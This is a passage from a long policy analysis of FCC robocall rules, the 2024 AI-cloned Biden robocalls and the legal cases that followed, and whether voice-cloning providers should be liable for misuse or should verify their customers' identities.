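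The FCC is also investigating whether people create "dummy" filings in advance, which would let a fraudster whose company loses access switch to another name already in the database. Other filings use stolen identities. The FCC removed Chase Tech because its filing contained the personal details of someone who had no connection to the company.

Comparing filings would catch some of these cases. The July 2026 notice suggests checking addresses, telephone numbers, owners and filing agents against those of removed companies, and looking for plans with nearly identical text. Numeracle wants the FCC to combine the filings with traceback records and honeypot data. But honest companies can share an office building or a consultant, so rejecting matches automatically could shut out a legitimate business.

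A ban on individuals would address the problem more directly. In 2023 the FCC declined to bar the owners and managers of offending companies from the rest of the industry, citing limited evidence and possible harm to uninvolved businesses. It is now considering temporary or permanent bans from the database for people as well as companies. These bans would work only if the FCC could identify the real owners, who may put someone else's name on the filing.

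Companies do not always comply after being removed and reinstated. In March 2026 the FCC ordered 35 provisionally reinstated companies to correct deficient filings or explain why it should not remove them again.

### How much must a company know?

Few dispute that a company should be held responsible for calls it knows are illegal, but it is harder to decide what to do about a company that could have known and did not look. In 2023 the FCC rejected a proposal to fine or remove companies that "knew or should have known" a call was illegal, because it considered the standard unrealistic and feared major disruption to the market. Yet the FCC had also said it would treat a company's robocall plan as deficient if the company carried illegal robocalls through negligence, which is a similar standard.

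Suppose an intermediate company receives 200,000 calls in a day from a new business partner. Most last a few seconds, and the displayed numbers keep changing. If regulators have to prove actual knowledge, they need something like a traceback request that warned the company about these calls. Under a "should have known" standard, the calling pattern might be enough.

Requiring actual knowledge rewards companies for not checking, a serious weakness when checking could lose them a customer. But a "should have known" standard leaves companies guessing what regulators will later consider obvious. For example, a pharmacy's reminder calls are short, as many illegal robocalls are, and a company afraid of fines might refuse to carry them. In May 2026 the FCC reopened the question of which standard to use for the Know Your Upstream Provider (KYUP) duty, and in July it did the same for removals.

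A safe harbor, which protects a company from punishment if it meets certain conditions, could reduce that uncertainty. The FCC proposed one for companies that refuse service to another company for objectively reasonable reasons. It also asked about a second one for companies that accept calls only from partners with a signing token. The second would be easy to use but would offer weak protection against bad calls, because the Governance Authority has rarely removed anyone for signing calls improperly. The FCC also worried that companies relying on the second safe harbor would not collect the information they need to notice later problems.

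### The proposed vetting list

The May 2026 notice would raise the general KYUP duty to the "affirmative, effective measures" that the KYC duty already requires, and add a list of minimum checks. Before accepting calls from another company, and again when renewing a contract, a telephone company would have to:

- **Collect information.** This includes business names used in the past three years, a real physical address, payment details, government identification for the company's leaders, and the names of everyone who owns at least 10 percent. The applicant would also have to disclose investigations in the past five years and any refusal of service by another telephone company.
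- **Check compliance.** The company would look for the applicant in the FCC's database, confirm that it has a signing token if it needs one, and search for past enforcement actions.
- **Verify the answers.** Someone would have to speak to one of the applicant's leaders, test its contact details and look for warning signs, such as payment in cryptocurrency or a website with stock photos of supposed staff.
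- **Monitor the calls.** The company would use call-analysis software and investigate reports of illegal calls or false attestation.
- **Act on the results.** It would refuse or end service if it had reasonable grounds to think that the other company was likely to send illegal calls.

The rule would also drop the "high volume" threshold, and failures could bring a starting fine of $2,500 a call. After repeated tracebacks, SK Teleco's business partners would have had to evaluate the company and probably end service. The deadline for acting is undecided. The FCC suggested 30 days, while ZipDX suggested 72 hours if the other company does not resolve the problem.

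The checks would make it more expensive to set up a series of shell companies. They would be less effective against a patient fraudster who mixes illegal calls with legal ones or makes illegal calls in short bursts. The FCC asked whether service should have to end once a set percentage of calls are suspicious. A fixed percentage would be easier to enforce, but fraudsters would know how many illegal calls they could safely add.

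Cost is another objection. The FCC believes that responsible companies already do much of this work and that the largest costs would fall on those that do almost none. It may be right about large companies, but a rural company with a handful of staff could find the paperwork harder. The FCC would let companies hire outside firms for the checks, though the companies would remain responsible for the results. It also asked what alternatives would suit small companies.

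Stricter duties could also give large companies an excuse to refuse calls from smaller competitors. The proposed test of objective reasonableness is meant to prevent that, and a company would have to give written reasons five business days before cutting another off. But the FCC expects the companies to resolve most disputes themselves, which favors the larger one, and the smaller one could lose its customers during the dispute.

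The FCC was still considering these proposals in September 2026, when 49 attorneys general filed comments supporting stricter vetting. That month it also proposed a scorecard of how well telephone companies tackle illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). A public score could give companies a commercial reason to avoid bad partners. The score would have to account for size, since a company that carries a billion calls will appear in more tracebacks than one that carries a million, even if the larger company is more careful.

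The database proposals are proceeding separately. In its summary *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the law firm Wiley counts four other major FCC rulemakings between late March and late July. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that the attorneys general also sent the FCC suggestions on the database.

Even if the FCC adopted the vetting rules quickly, they would take effect at least 12 months after publication, and companies would have another six months to review their existing partners. If the FCC published the rules in January 2027, those reviews could run until the middle of 2028, seven years after the first signing deadline.

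## What is a voice provider responsible for today?

On 21 January 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. A voice provider's software produced the imitation, and Lingo Telecom signed thousands of the calls at level A. Regulators and private plaintiffs pursued the caller and the companies that carried the calls, but not the voice provider. US law still puts most of the responsibility for a cloned voice on the person who uses it.

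### How the calls were made

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the scheme from the participants' emails and text messages. On Friday 19 January, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, asked Voice Broadcasting to run a robocall that Sunday night. Early on Saturday he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician he knew. Carpenter used software on ElevenLabs' website and sent back two versions of the recording 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. According to PolitiFact, Carpenter told NBC News that the work took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

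Kramer also needed a number to display, and he wanted one with a New Hampshire area code because people are more likely to answer a local call. He found one in federal election records that belonged to a prominent Democrat who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name in the primary.

Voice Broadcasting, which has the same owners as Life Corporation, used Life's services and equipment to place the calls. It had made 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening. Life sent 3,978 of them through Lingo, which put them onto the public network. Lingo's customer was Life, so Lingo had no direct dealings with Kramer.

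The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) explains how the calls got level A. Lingo gave that level to calls from numbers that Lingo itself had assigned. It did the same for other companies' numbers if the customer ticked a box on a one-page form, promising to identify its own customers and to have a verified association with the numbers used. Life completed the form in July 2021, and two and a half years later Lingo relied on it for a number that belonged to someone who had never heard of Life's client.

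Lingo's account of this changed. In February 2024 it told the FCC that its equipment had "inadvertently" signed the calls at level A. In March it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The later settlement lists two further grounds, Lingo's past research on Life and Life's 16-year record as a customer, but neither was evidence about the number.

### What happened to the caller

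The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm. According to CyberScoop, the fine was $1,000 for each of 3,000 spoofed calls, doubled because the conduct was egregious. Kramer did not contest the fine but has said he will not pay it.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted organizing the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared his candidacy there. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls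 mimicking Biden*). Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which argument succeeded.

The League of Women Voters and three individual voters also sued Kramer. He never appeared, so the court treated their factual allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter, made up of $500 under the federal robocall statute and $2,000 under state election law, with both amounts tripled because he had acted knowingly. All three voters had recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway. Kramer's acquittal did not block these claims, because a civil plaintiff only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. The court later entered judgment on all four claims and barred him from running similar campaigns anywhere in the country, according to the League of Women Voters. A default judgment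 is weak precedent because nobody argued the defendant's side.

### What happened to Lingo and to ElevenLabs

The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls the agency had verified. Shortly before the FCC published the proposal, Lingo disclosed that it had given level A to 13,235 calls from Life. The FCC had no time to check that figure, so the proposed fine did not reflect it. Lingo settled for $1 million, payable in four installments over a year.

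The settlement in the FCC's *Order* (2024) also lets Lingo give level A only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself supplied to the caller. Before serving a business that connects its own phone system to Lingo's network, Lingo must obtain records confirming the business's legal name, address and telephone number, and confirm that no court or agency has found the business in breach of robocall law. Lingo may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash as payment for carrying calls. Before carrying calls for another telephone company, it must confirm with the Industry Traceback Group that the company has answered the group's traceback requests on time for the past year. The compliance program runs for three years, until August 2027, unless the FCC extends it for a violation.

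The limit on level A would have prevented the false signatures. The customer checks would probably not have stopped the calls, since Life was an established business with a real address. Lingo could still have signed the calls at level B, without verifying the number, and carried them.

Lingo told the federal court that it was a victim of the scheme, not a participant, according to Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer*. The plaintiffs agreed to drop Lingo from the case in March 2025. Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted a judgment that requires them to adopt a compliance plan and acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

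Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, analyzed the recording and estimated a 99 percent likelihood that ElevenLabs' software had made it. ElevenLabs traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account, according to a person familiar with the matter in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). The FCC's order against Kramer identifies ElevenLabs as the source of the software but does not accuse it of wrongdoing, and the League's lawsuit did not name it as a defendant.

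The FCC's cases concerned the calling number, not the voice. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the agency accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of violating the robocall statute. It could have brought the same charges if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. Lingo paid because it had a legal duty to grade its calls and graded them wrongly. ElevenLabs had no comparable duty to vouch for its customer or for the speaker's consent, so it made no false statement that the FCC could punish.

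### The robocall statute

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the called person's consent, with some exceptions. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that "artificial" includes voices generated by AI. The ruling made little difference to calls like Kramer's, which already counted as prerecorded because they played a recording. It matters more for voice agents, which generate each reply during the call.

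The ruling binds whoever places the call (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*, 2024). The statute makes it illegal to "initiate" such a call. The New Hampshire court held that a person does this by taking the steps needed to physically place the call, or by having an agent do so. Kramer was liable because Voice Broadcasting and Life acted for him. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the FCC said in 2015 that the term also covers anyone "so involved in the placing of a specific telephone call" as to count as its initiator.

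A voice provider that only turns text into audio does neither of these things, but one that sells a complete calling service, in which its own software dials the numbers and conducts the conversation, comes much closer.

Courts may also depart from the FCC's reading. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that the agency's interpretations of the statute do not bind federal trial courts. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) maintains that AI calls still require consent, which seems likely, since a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. But the Fifth Circuit has already set aside the FCC's requirement that consent to recorded or artificial-voice sales calls be in writing, according to Perkins Coie's *Dialing Back FCC’s Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*. The FTC's separate written-consent rule still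 stands.

### The FTC and those who supply the means

The FTC can act against voice providers directly under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy. The law's main weakness is that the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, though it can seek fines when a company breaks a more specific rule.

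One such rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits impersonating a government agency or a business. It covers a fraudster who uses a synthetic voice to pose as a bank, but not one who poses as the victim's daughter. The FTC also considered banning the supply of the means of impersonation, but left that out of the final rule. In February 2024 it proposed a revised version of that ban, along with an extension to the impersonation of individuals, but neither is part of the rule that took effect in April. Under the revised ban, a company would be liable if it provided goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that customers would use them to impersonate others unlawfully.

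The debate over "reason to know" resembles the one about telephone companies that could have known about illegal calls but did not look for them. Two FTC cases illustrate the positions.

- **Qchex.** This website let customers create and send checks drawn on any bank account whose details they typed in, with little verification. Fraudsters used it heavily. In 2010, in *FTC v. Neovi*, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the operator had itself caused the harm, even though its customers had entered the false details.
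- **Rytr.** This AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive shoppers, over the dissent of two commissioners who objected to punishing a tool because some people might misuse it. The company accepted an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside.

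The operator of Qchex kept running it despite extensive evidence of fraud, whereas the case against Rytr rested largely on what its customers might do. A voice provider that ignores repeated reports about a customer would look more like Qchex. The FTC's telemarketing rule similarly forbids giving substantial help to a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule. The FTC has used this provision against telephone companies, and nothing in it excludes voice providers.

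### Laws on voice and likeness

State laws come closest to recognizing a right in a person's voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects an identifiable voice, whether real or simulated, against unauthorized use. It mainly imposes liability on people who use or publish the voice knowing they lack permission. It also covers anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorization. That probably excludes a general cloning service, whose customers mostly have permission, but it could include a website selling imitations of one singer.

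Pennsylvania and Washington have passed laws against forged digital likenesses. Pennsylvania's is a criminal statute, with a felony charge for using a forgery to commit fraud, so prosecutors must prove intent. A voice provider that never looks at its customers' text would seldom have that intent.

Voice providers face more legal risk when they choose the voices themselves. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed two voice actors' federal trademark claims against Lovo but allowed them to proceed with state-law claims. The actors allege that Lovo obtained their recordings under false pretenses and sold clones of their voices under other names.

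The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people a national right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would make people liable for producing or publishing unauthorized replicas and require online platforms to remove them after a complaint. Voice providers would be liable for tools designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of specific people, a limit much like Tennessee's. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

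### Two approaches outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer systems for generating synthetic audio to mark the output so that software can recognize it. People and businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose them. A provider could meet the marking requirement without asking whose voice the customer has cloned.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, go further. A company that offers voice editing or cloning must verify its users' identities and prompt them to inform the person whose voice they are using and to obtain that person's separate consent. The company does not have to confirm that the person agreed. Chinese courts can still hold companies liable for unauthorized cloning. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan from the company that had supplied recordings of her and the software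 company that had used them to build an AI voice.

| Law | Duty on the voice provider | Duty on the user or caller | Duty on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| US robocall statute | None, unless it places the call | Obtain consent from the person called | None |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Same, if acting as a business | Same |
| FTC impersonation rule | None specific to suppliers | Do not pose as a business or government agency | None |
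| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Do not offer tools made primarily for unauthorized imitation | Do not use a voice without permission | Do not knowingly publish unauthorized imitations |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Similar to Tennessee's | Do not make or publish unauthorized replicas | Remove replicas after a complaint |
| EU AI Act | Mark synthetic audio | Disclose deepfakes | None under these provisions |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Verify users and prompt them to obtain consent | Obtain consent | Separate labeling duties |

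### The complaint against Speechify

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) urges the FTC and attorneys general to use existing law against Speechify, a voice provider. The group prepared the complaint, dated 27 July, with students at UCLA's law school. It does not begin a lawsuit, and the agencies are free to ignore it.

The group opened accounts with Speechify, which required only an email address, and tested its products. The cloning service prompted the speaker to read a script aloud but accepted a recording of something else. A user could skip this step by uploading an audio file and ticking a box to claim the right to use the voice. The group then used cloned and ready-made voices to read known scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. They also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and reproduced the New Hampshire message.

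The first of the complaint's two arguments under Section 5 is that weak checks are unfair. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. People whose voices are cloned by strangers are not Speechify's customers and cannot protect themselves. The complaint also contends that better checks would cost the company little.

The complaint's second argument is deception. By asking for a script and a declaration of rights, Speechify implies that it prevents unauthorized cloning. The complaint contrasts this with the company's advertising, which offered to "clone anyone's voice in seconds", and with its promotion of an Obama voice simulator. The testers found no evidence that Obama had licensed the simulator.

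Deception is easier to prove, because the testers could show that the script check did not work. But a company with no check would make no such implied promise, so a rule based only on deception would reward voice providers for dropping their weak safeguards. Unfairness avoids that problem but requires proof of injury, for which the evidence is thinner. The complaint cites $3.5 billion in losses in 2025, but that total covers every kind of impostor scam, and the complaint's main argument identifies no victim of a Speechify clone.

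Some of the other claims are weaker still. The complaint treats the paid subscription as a failed safeguard, though it concedes that the limit on free downloads exists to make money. It also objects to Speechify's refund policy, which has nothing to do with impersonation.

The complaint gives only one side. Speechify might defend itself by pointing to its terms, which, according to the complaint, forbid deceptive clones made without the speaker's consent and leave compliance to the user. Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions for a 2025 investigation of voice cloning companies. The complaint cites the resulting report to argue that Speechify has known since then that its checks are weak.

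### Should voice providers be liable for misuse?

The New Hampshire case gives a practical reason to hold voice providers liable. Prosecutors failed to convict the caller, who also refuses to pay his fine, while the telephone company settled and changed its procedures. Like a telephone company, a hosted voice provider is easier to find than its customers. It is also the only business that handles the speaker's recording before the clone exists, so it can intervene earlier than any telephone company.

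The main objection to holding voice providers responsible is that cloning is a general-purpose tool. The Biden script asked for no money and contained no obvious fraud, so software looking for scam language might well have let it through. The harm depended on the false number and the list of voters, neither of which ElevenLabs handled. This is a good argument against making voice providers answer for everything their customers do, but it is less persuasive against a specific duty to check consent, because ElevenLabs did not need to understand the script to recognize the sitting president's voice. Recognition would not help if the voice belonged to an unknown person.

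Free speech is a harder problem, because the First Amendment protects parody and political criticism, and a politician is unlikely to let a satirist clone their voice. A company facing large penalties would probably refuse such customers. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds. That law restricted what people could publish. A consent check before cloning would apply whatever the message, so it may be easier to defend, but it would still prevent some lawful speech.

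Voice providers can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. The same judge relied on it to strike down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. It is much less clear whether Section 230 protects the company that generated the audio.

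The complaint against Speechify argues that Section 230, which generally shields websites from liability for their users' content, does not protect the company. It reasons that the customer provides only a short sample and some text, while Speechify's model creates the speech. The complaint relies on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which an appeals court denied immunity to a website that had helped make its users' content illegal. It also cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court allowed a claim that Snapchat's speed filter encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim was about the product's design.

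Speechify could reply that its customers choose the voice and write every word, so whatever makes a recording fraudulent comes from them. That argument is serious when the customer uploads the voice, but much weaker for the Obama simulator, which Speechify offered itself. The complaint also overstates one point. It quotes a clause of Section 230 that lets states enforce consistent laws, but the next sentence of the statute blocks inconsistent state claims.

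Section 230 may not block claims under voice-likeness laws, because it does not limit intellectual property law. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state intellectual property laws, so a claim under Tennessee's law could survive in only some parts of the country. The NO FAKES bill would resolve this for the national right it creates by classifying that right as intellectual property.

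## Should voice providers verify who their customers are?

Voice providers have good reason to identify customers who clone other people's voices or generate speech in bulk, and much weaker reason to identify everyone else. Identity checks mostly help after misuse, when they give investigators a name and make it harder for a banned customer to return. Since 2020, the FCC has required telephone companies to know their customers, but there is little evidence of how much fraud this has prevented.

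### The telephone standard

The 2020 rule requires "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls. According to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), companies could comply in any way that actually restricted illegal calls. The agency advised caution with customers who wanted to place large numbers of calls, but let each company decide what number counted as large.

Regulators can judge whether such measures are effective only after illegal calls have gone out and someone has traced them. Until then, a company that accepts a signed form and a company that investigates each applicant can both claim to comply, and the one that accepts the form spends less and signs up customers faster. Lingo relied on a one-page form for the fake Biden calls. The open standard also gave companies a defense. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Telnyx, a telephone company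 that the FCC accused of failing to know its customers, argued that the agency had never explained what reasonable checks were.

The FCC's 2024 settlement with Lingo came closer to listing the required checks. Lingo has to confirm a business customer's name, address and telephone number. It also has to obtain recent proof that the business is in good standing where it was formed, a tax or registration number, and evidence that it actually operates, such as a website or storefront.

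### What the FCC would add

The FCC adopted its notice on 30 April 2026 and asked whether to require similar checks across the industry.

| Step | All new and renewing customers | High-volume customers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Name, physical address, government ID number and another phone number | Intended use of the service, and the internet address the calls will come from |
| Verify | Supporting records, such as a copy of the ID | Company formation records, proof of good standing, outside records of the address, and signs of a real business |
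| Recheck | When calling patterns change, or at fixed intervals such as every year | Same |
| Keep | Until four years after the customer leaves | Same |

The time limit for penalizing illegal spoofing is four years. The notice also lists warning signs that should prompt a closer look, including a virtual office, a newly created website and payment in cryptocurrency.

Nearly all of this is still a set of questions. The only rule text in the notice would set a starting fine of $2,500 a call for breaking the customer rule. At that rate, Lingo could have been fined nearly $10 million for the 3,978 fake Biden calls, compared with the $1 million it agreed to pay. The FCC (2026) accepted comments until 25 June and replies until 27 July, and does not appear to have adopted a final rule since. The November vote that Phillips reported was about companies' access to telephone numbers.

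The FCC also asked whether companies that follow a baseline list should be safe from enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), which other consumer groups joined, opposed this, arguing that companies would complete the list and stop looking for illegal callers. But Telnyx was also right that a company should be able to find out what regulators expect. A regulator could address both concerns by setting minimum steps and keeping the general duty, so that completing the list would not excuse a company that ignores obvious fraud.

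### What voice providers ask for

Some voice providers ask for very little. Speechify, for example, required only an email address when the Consumer Federation of America opened accounts there for its 2026 draft complaint. According to ElevenLabs' *Safety* page, that company vets customers when they sign up, but the page gives no details. ElevenLabs' *Help Center* and the company's other help pages describe a series of checks, each of which unlocks something more. Two other companies take different approaches, which they explain in Dreamtonics' *About Identity Verification for Vocoflex* and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

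| Company | What the customer supplies | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | An email address | An account |
| ElevenLabs | A paid subscription | Further use for some customers whose free access its abuse detectors have cut off |
| ElevenLabs | A live reading that matches the uploaded voice | Professional voice cloning |
| ElevenLabs | A professional clone that a person has verified | Sharing the voice with other customers |
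| ElevenLabs | A US tax form | Payment to voice actors |
| Dreamtonics | An identity check by an outside firm | Vocoflex, its voice-changing software |
| OpenAI | Government ID, if the company asks for it | Eligibility to use its services generally |

ElevenLabs seems to collect its most formal evidence of identity from the people it pays. The live reading indicates that the customer is the recorded speaker, but does not establish that person's name. It also applies only to professional cloning, although an instant clone made from ten seconds of audio would probably be good enough for a fraudulent phone call.

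Dreamtonics is much stricter. Buyers cannot activate Vocoflex until ComplyCube, an identity-checking company, has verified them. OpenAI, whose many products include speech models, asks only some users for ID but makes no exceptions for those it asks. Google's approach to ordinary accounts, described in *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*, is a useful model for a service with millions of users. People who decline to verify themselves can keep their accounts but cannot use features that Google considers likely to attract abuse.

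### What each check can achieve

Suppose a fraudster wants to clone a young woman's voice and use it to ask her mother for money.

Asking customers for an email address barely slows a fraudster, who can create a new one in a minute. It helps only if the fraudster reuses an address that someone can recognize.

A payment card is more useful because the bank that issued it has usually identified the cardholder, so investigators can ask the bank who that is. The voice provider can also notice when several accounts use the same card. A stolen card defeats both purposes, and a prepaid card bought with cash may too.

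A document check makes it even harder for a banned fraudster to return. If the provider refuses to open a second account with the same passport, each ban uses up an identity. But a fraudster can buy a stolen identity or pay someone else to open the account. If someone else opens it, the document is genuine, and investigators will find the person who rented out their name. Fraudsters can also use synthetic media to fake the evidence of identity. In 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency warned banks about fraud schemes that involve deepfakes.

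Business checks have a similar weakness, because a legally registered company can exist only to hide its owners. The callers in the FCC's largest robocall case used shell companies and stolen identities to place more than five billion calls in three months. *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), comments to the FCC from the civil liberties groups CDT and EPIC, argues that the callers' credentials would probably have passed the proposed checks.

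A document check would presumably have approved Paul Carpenter, a real person who made the Biden recording and later spoke openly to reporters about it. ElevenLabs would have had his verified name, but Kramer's name would not have appeared on the account. The check would have made the investigation easier without preventing the calls.

The National Consumer Law Center argues that checks can deter even callers who are willing to lie, because false credentials cost money, expose callers to further criminal charges and leave their operations vulnerable if the company discovers the lie. This is plausible, but the effect depends on how much a fraudster earns from each identity. The median reported loss to phone fraud is $1,835, so the money taken from one victim could pay for several false identities. Checks are therefore likely to discourage pranksters and harassers more than professional fraudsters.

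The timing of a check also matters more for voice providers. A telephone company stops a customer's calls by disconnecting the customer, but recordings that a customer has already downloaded still work after a voice provider closes the account. The ElevenLabs help page *Voice Cloning* explains that customers cannot export the clone itself, so a banned customer cannot make it say anything new. But the customer can upload the same ten seconds of speech to another service. Rechecking customers when their behavior changes, as the FCC suggests, would therefore come too late for many voice frauds. It would help more with voice agents, which need the provider's service throughout each call.

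### Do customer checks reduce fraud?

The FCC's main precedent for customer checks is banking. US banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, verify them, and keep the records for five years after the account closes. The FCC calls this a good model, but its notice cites no measurement of how much fraud the bank rules have prevented. CDT and EPIC told the FCC it had not shown that the proposed checks would deter scammers or help investigators find them.

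Even good results from banks might not carry over to voice providers. A bank holds the customer's money, can freeze it, and can trace where it went, while a voice provider sees neither the payment nor the victim.

Mobile phones offer some indirect evidence. Many people buy prepaid service anonymously, while customers who pay monthly in arrears usually undergo a credit check, so their telephone company knows who they are. According to a joint letter organized by CDT and EPIC (2026), FCC enforcement has consistently targeted internet calling companies, gateway providers and bulk operators. This suggests that cheap, high-volume access matters more than anonymity, since prepaid phones should be a major source of robocalls if anonymity were the main cause. However, enforcement records show only whom regulators chose to pursue, and fraudsters do buy prepaid SIM cards in bulk for SIM boxes.

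How well customer checks work also depends on the company that performs them. TransNexus' *Flood of comments received for FCC's proposed KYC rules* (2026) says that a few prolific signers of robocalls "seem intent on serving bad traffic no matter what". TransNexus thinks stricter rules might not stop these companies but would make them easier to punish.

Voice providers could produce better evidence than telephone regulators have. A provider could require identity documents from a random half of its new cloning customers and compare confirmed misuse in the two groups. Some fraudsters would open new accounts until they avoided the check, which would move misuse into the unchecked group and exaggerate the check's benefit. The provider would therefore have to track total misuse as well as the difference between the groups.

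### When the customer is another business

When someone clones a voice through a reseller such as 1min.AI, ElevenLabs' customer is the reseller, not the person using the clone. Telephone wholesalers have the same problem.

ElevenLabs deals with resale mainly through contracts. Its *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, covers people who use its technology through a reseller or another company's app. Its *OEM Terms* forbid businesses that build the service into their own products from supplying it to anyone who will resell it. That should keep the chain of resellers short if businesses comply.

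A usage policy does not identify anyone, however. In ElevenLabs' *Are there any restrictions on what voices I can upload* the company claims that it can instantly trace all audio from its models to the user responsible. If the audio came through a reseller, that trace would lead to the reseller's account unless the reseller had passed on information about its own users. Identifying the person would require four things:

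1. The reseller would verify its users to the voice provider's standard before letting them clone a voice.
2. It would attach a code to each request that only it could match to a particular user. Call signing already has a similar feature, the origin identifier. The voice provider could then recognize repeated abuse by one user without learning that user's name.
3. It would answer questions about a code within a fixed time, as telephone companies must answer traceback requests within 24 hours.
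4. The voice provider would test whether the reseller was doing all this and end its service if not.

The first step is the hardest to enforce, because the reseller earns more if it checks less. For telephone companies, the FCC declined to allow "KYC (know-your-customer) portability", which would let one company rely on another's checks. It feared this would create a loophole, and thought it might be as hard to comply with as doing the checks directly.

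Applying the same policy to voice providers would often be excessive. A language-learning app might have a million users who only listen to ready-made voices, and the voice provider has little reason to identify them all. Limiting the duty to resellers that offer cloning or bulk generation would cover most of the risk at a much lower cost.

### What identity checks cost

The most obvious drawback is the risk of a data breach. In 2021 a breach at T-Mobile exposed the Social Security and driver's license numbers of about 77 million people, according to Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining* (2026). T-Mobile is a large company with money to spend on security. The FCC counts about 4,100 small wired and wireless carriers in its notice, and many of them would have to store similar records.

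This risk would be worse for voice providers, because a cloning account may already contain a recording of the customer's voice. A thief with both that recording and a copy of the customer's passport would be well equipped to impersonate them. A voice provider could hire an outside firm, as Dreamtonics does, and keep only the result of the check. But that firm could attract thieves too, since it may hold documents from many companies' customers.

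Document checks also exclude people who lack ID. CDT and EPIC cite research finding that nearly 29 million US citizens of voting age have no valid driver's license and more than 7 million have no current government photo ID. People with disabilities are less likely than others to have a license, and ElevenLabs also serves people who have lost the ability to speak. A rule meant to stop fraudsters could keep some of them from recovering their own voices.

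The loss of anonymity caused the strongest reaction to the FCC's notice. Gioino (2026) reported critics' warnings that it could end the anonymous prepaid phone, and most of the roughly 332 early comments seem to have come from individuals. The 16 groups in Techdirt's account argued that a domestic violence survivor, for example, should be able to get a phone without creating a record that an abuser could follow.

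The National Consumer Law Center decides whether to support identity checks by asking whether the customer has another way to communicate. It supports checks on everyone who buys internet calling, because those customers already have an internet connection and can use an app such as Signal anonymously. It opposes checks on people who buy a single prepaid phone in a shop, because some of them have no alternative. This test also works well for voice providers. A whistleblower who wants to disguise their voice can use a ready-made synthetic voice, so checks on cloning would not stop them. A satirist who wants to imitate a politician has no such substitute and would have to trust the voice provider to keep their identity private.

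Small voice providers would find the checks harder to afford, and strict rules could push customers toward open-weight models, which require no sign-up. A skilled fraudster could avoid the checks by running such a model at home, so they would mainly hinder fraudsters who lack the skill or patience to do that.

### Stricter checks for riskier uses

The FCC asked whether to require more information from callers who place many calls, are based abroad or use equipment associated with robocalls. CDT and EPIC want any new checks limited to these callers. The National Consumer Law Center would vary the checks by type of service, requiring full checks for internet calling and bulk purchases of prepaid service, and none for traditional landlines.

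Call volume is a sensible basis for telephone rules because robocallers need to make many calls. It is a poor guide for cloning, where one short recording can be enough to defraud a family. Voice providers would do better to consider what the customer wants to do:

| Use | Identity check | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made voices in small amounts | Email address | The voice does not imitate someone the listener knows |
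| Ready-made voices in bulk, or in voice agents that place calls | Payment record and business check | One script can reach thousands of people |
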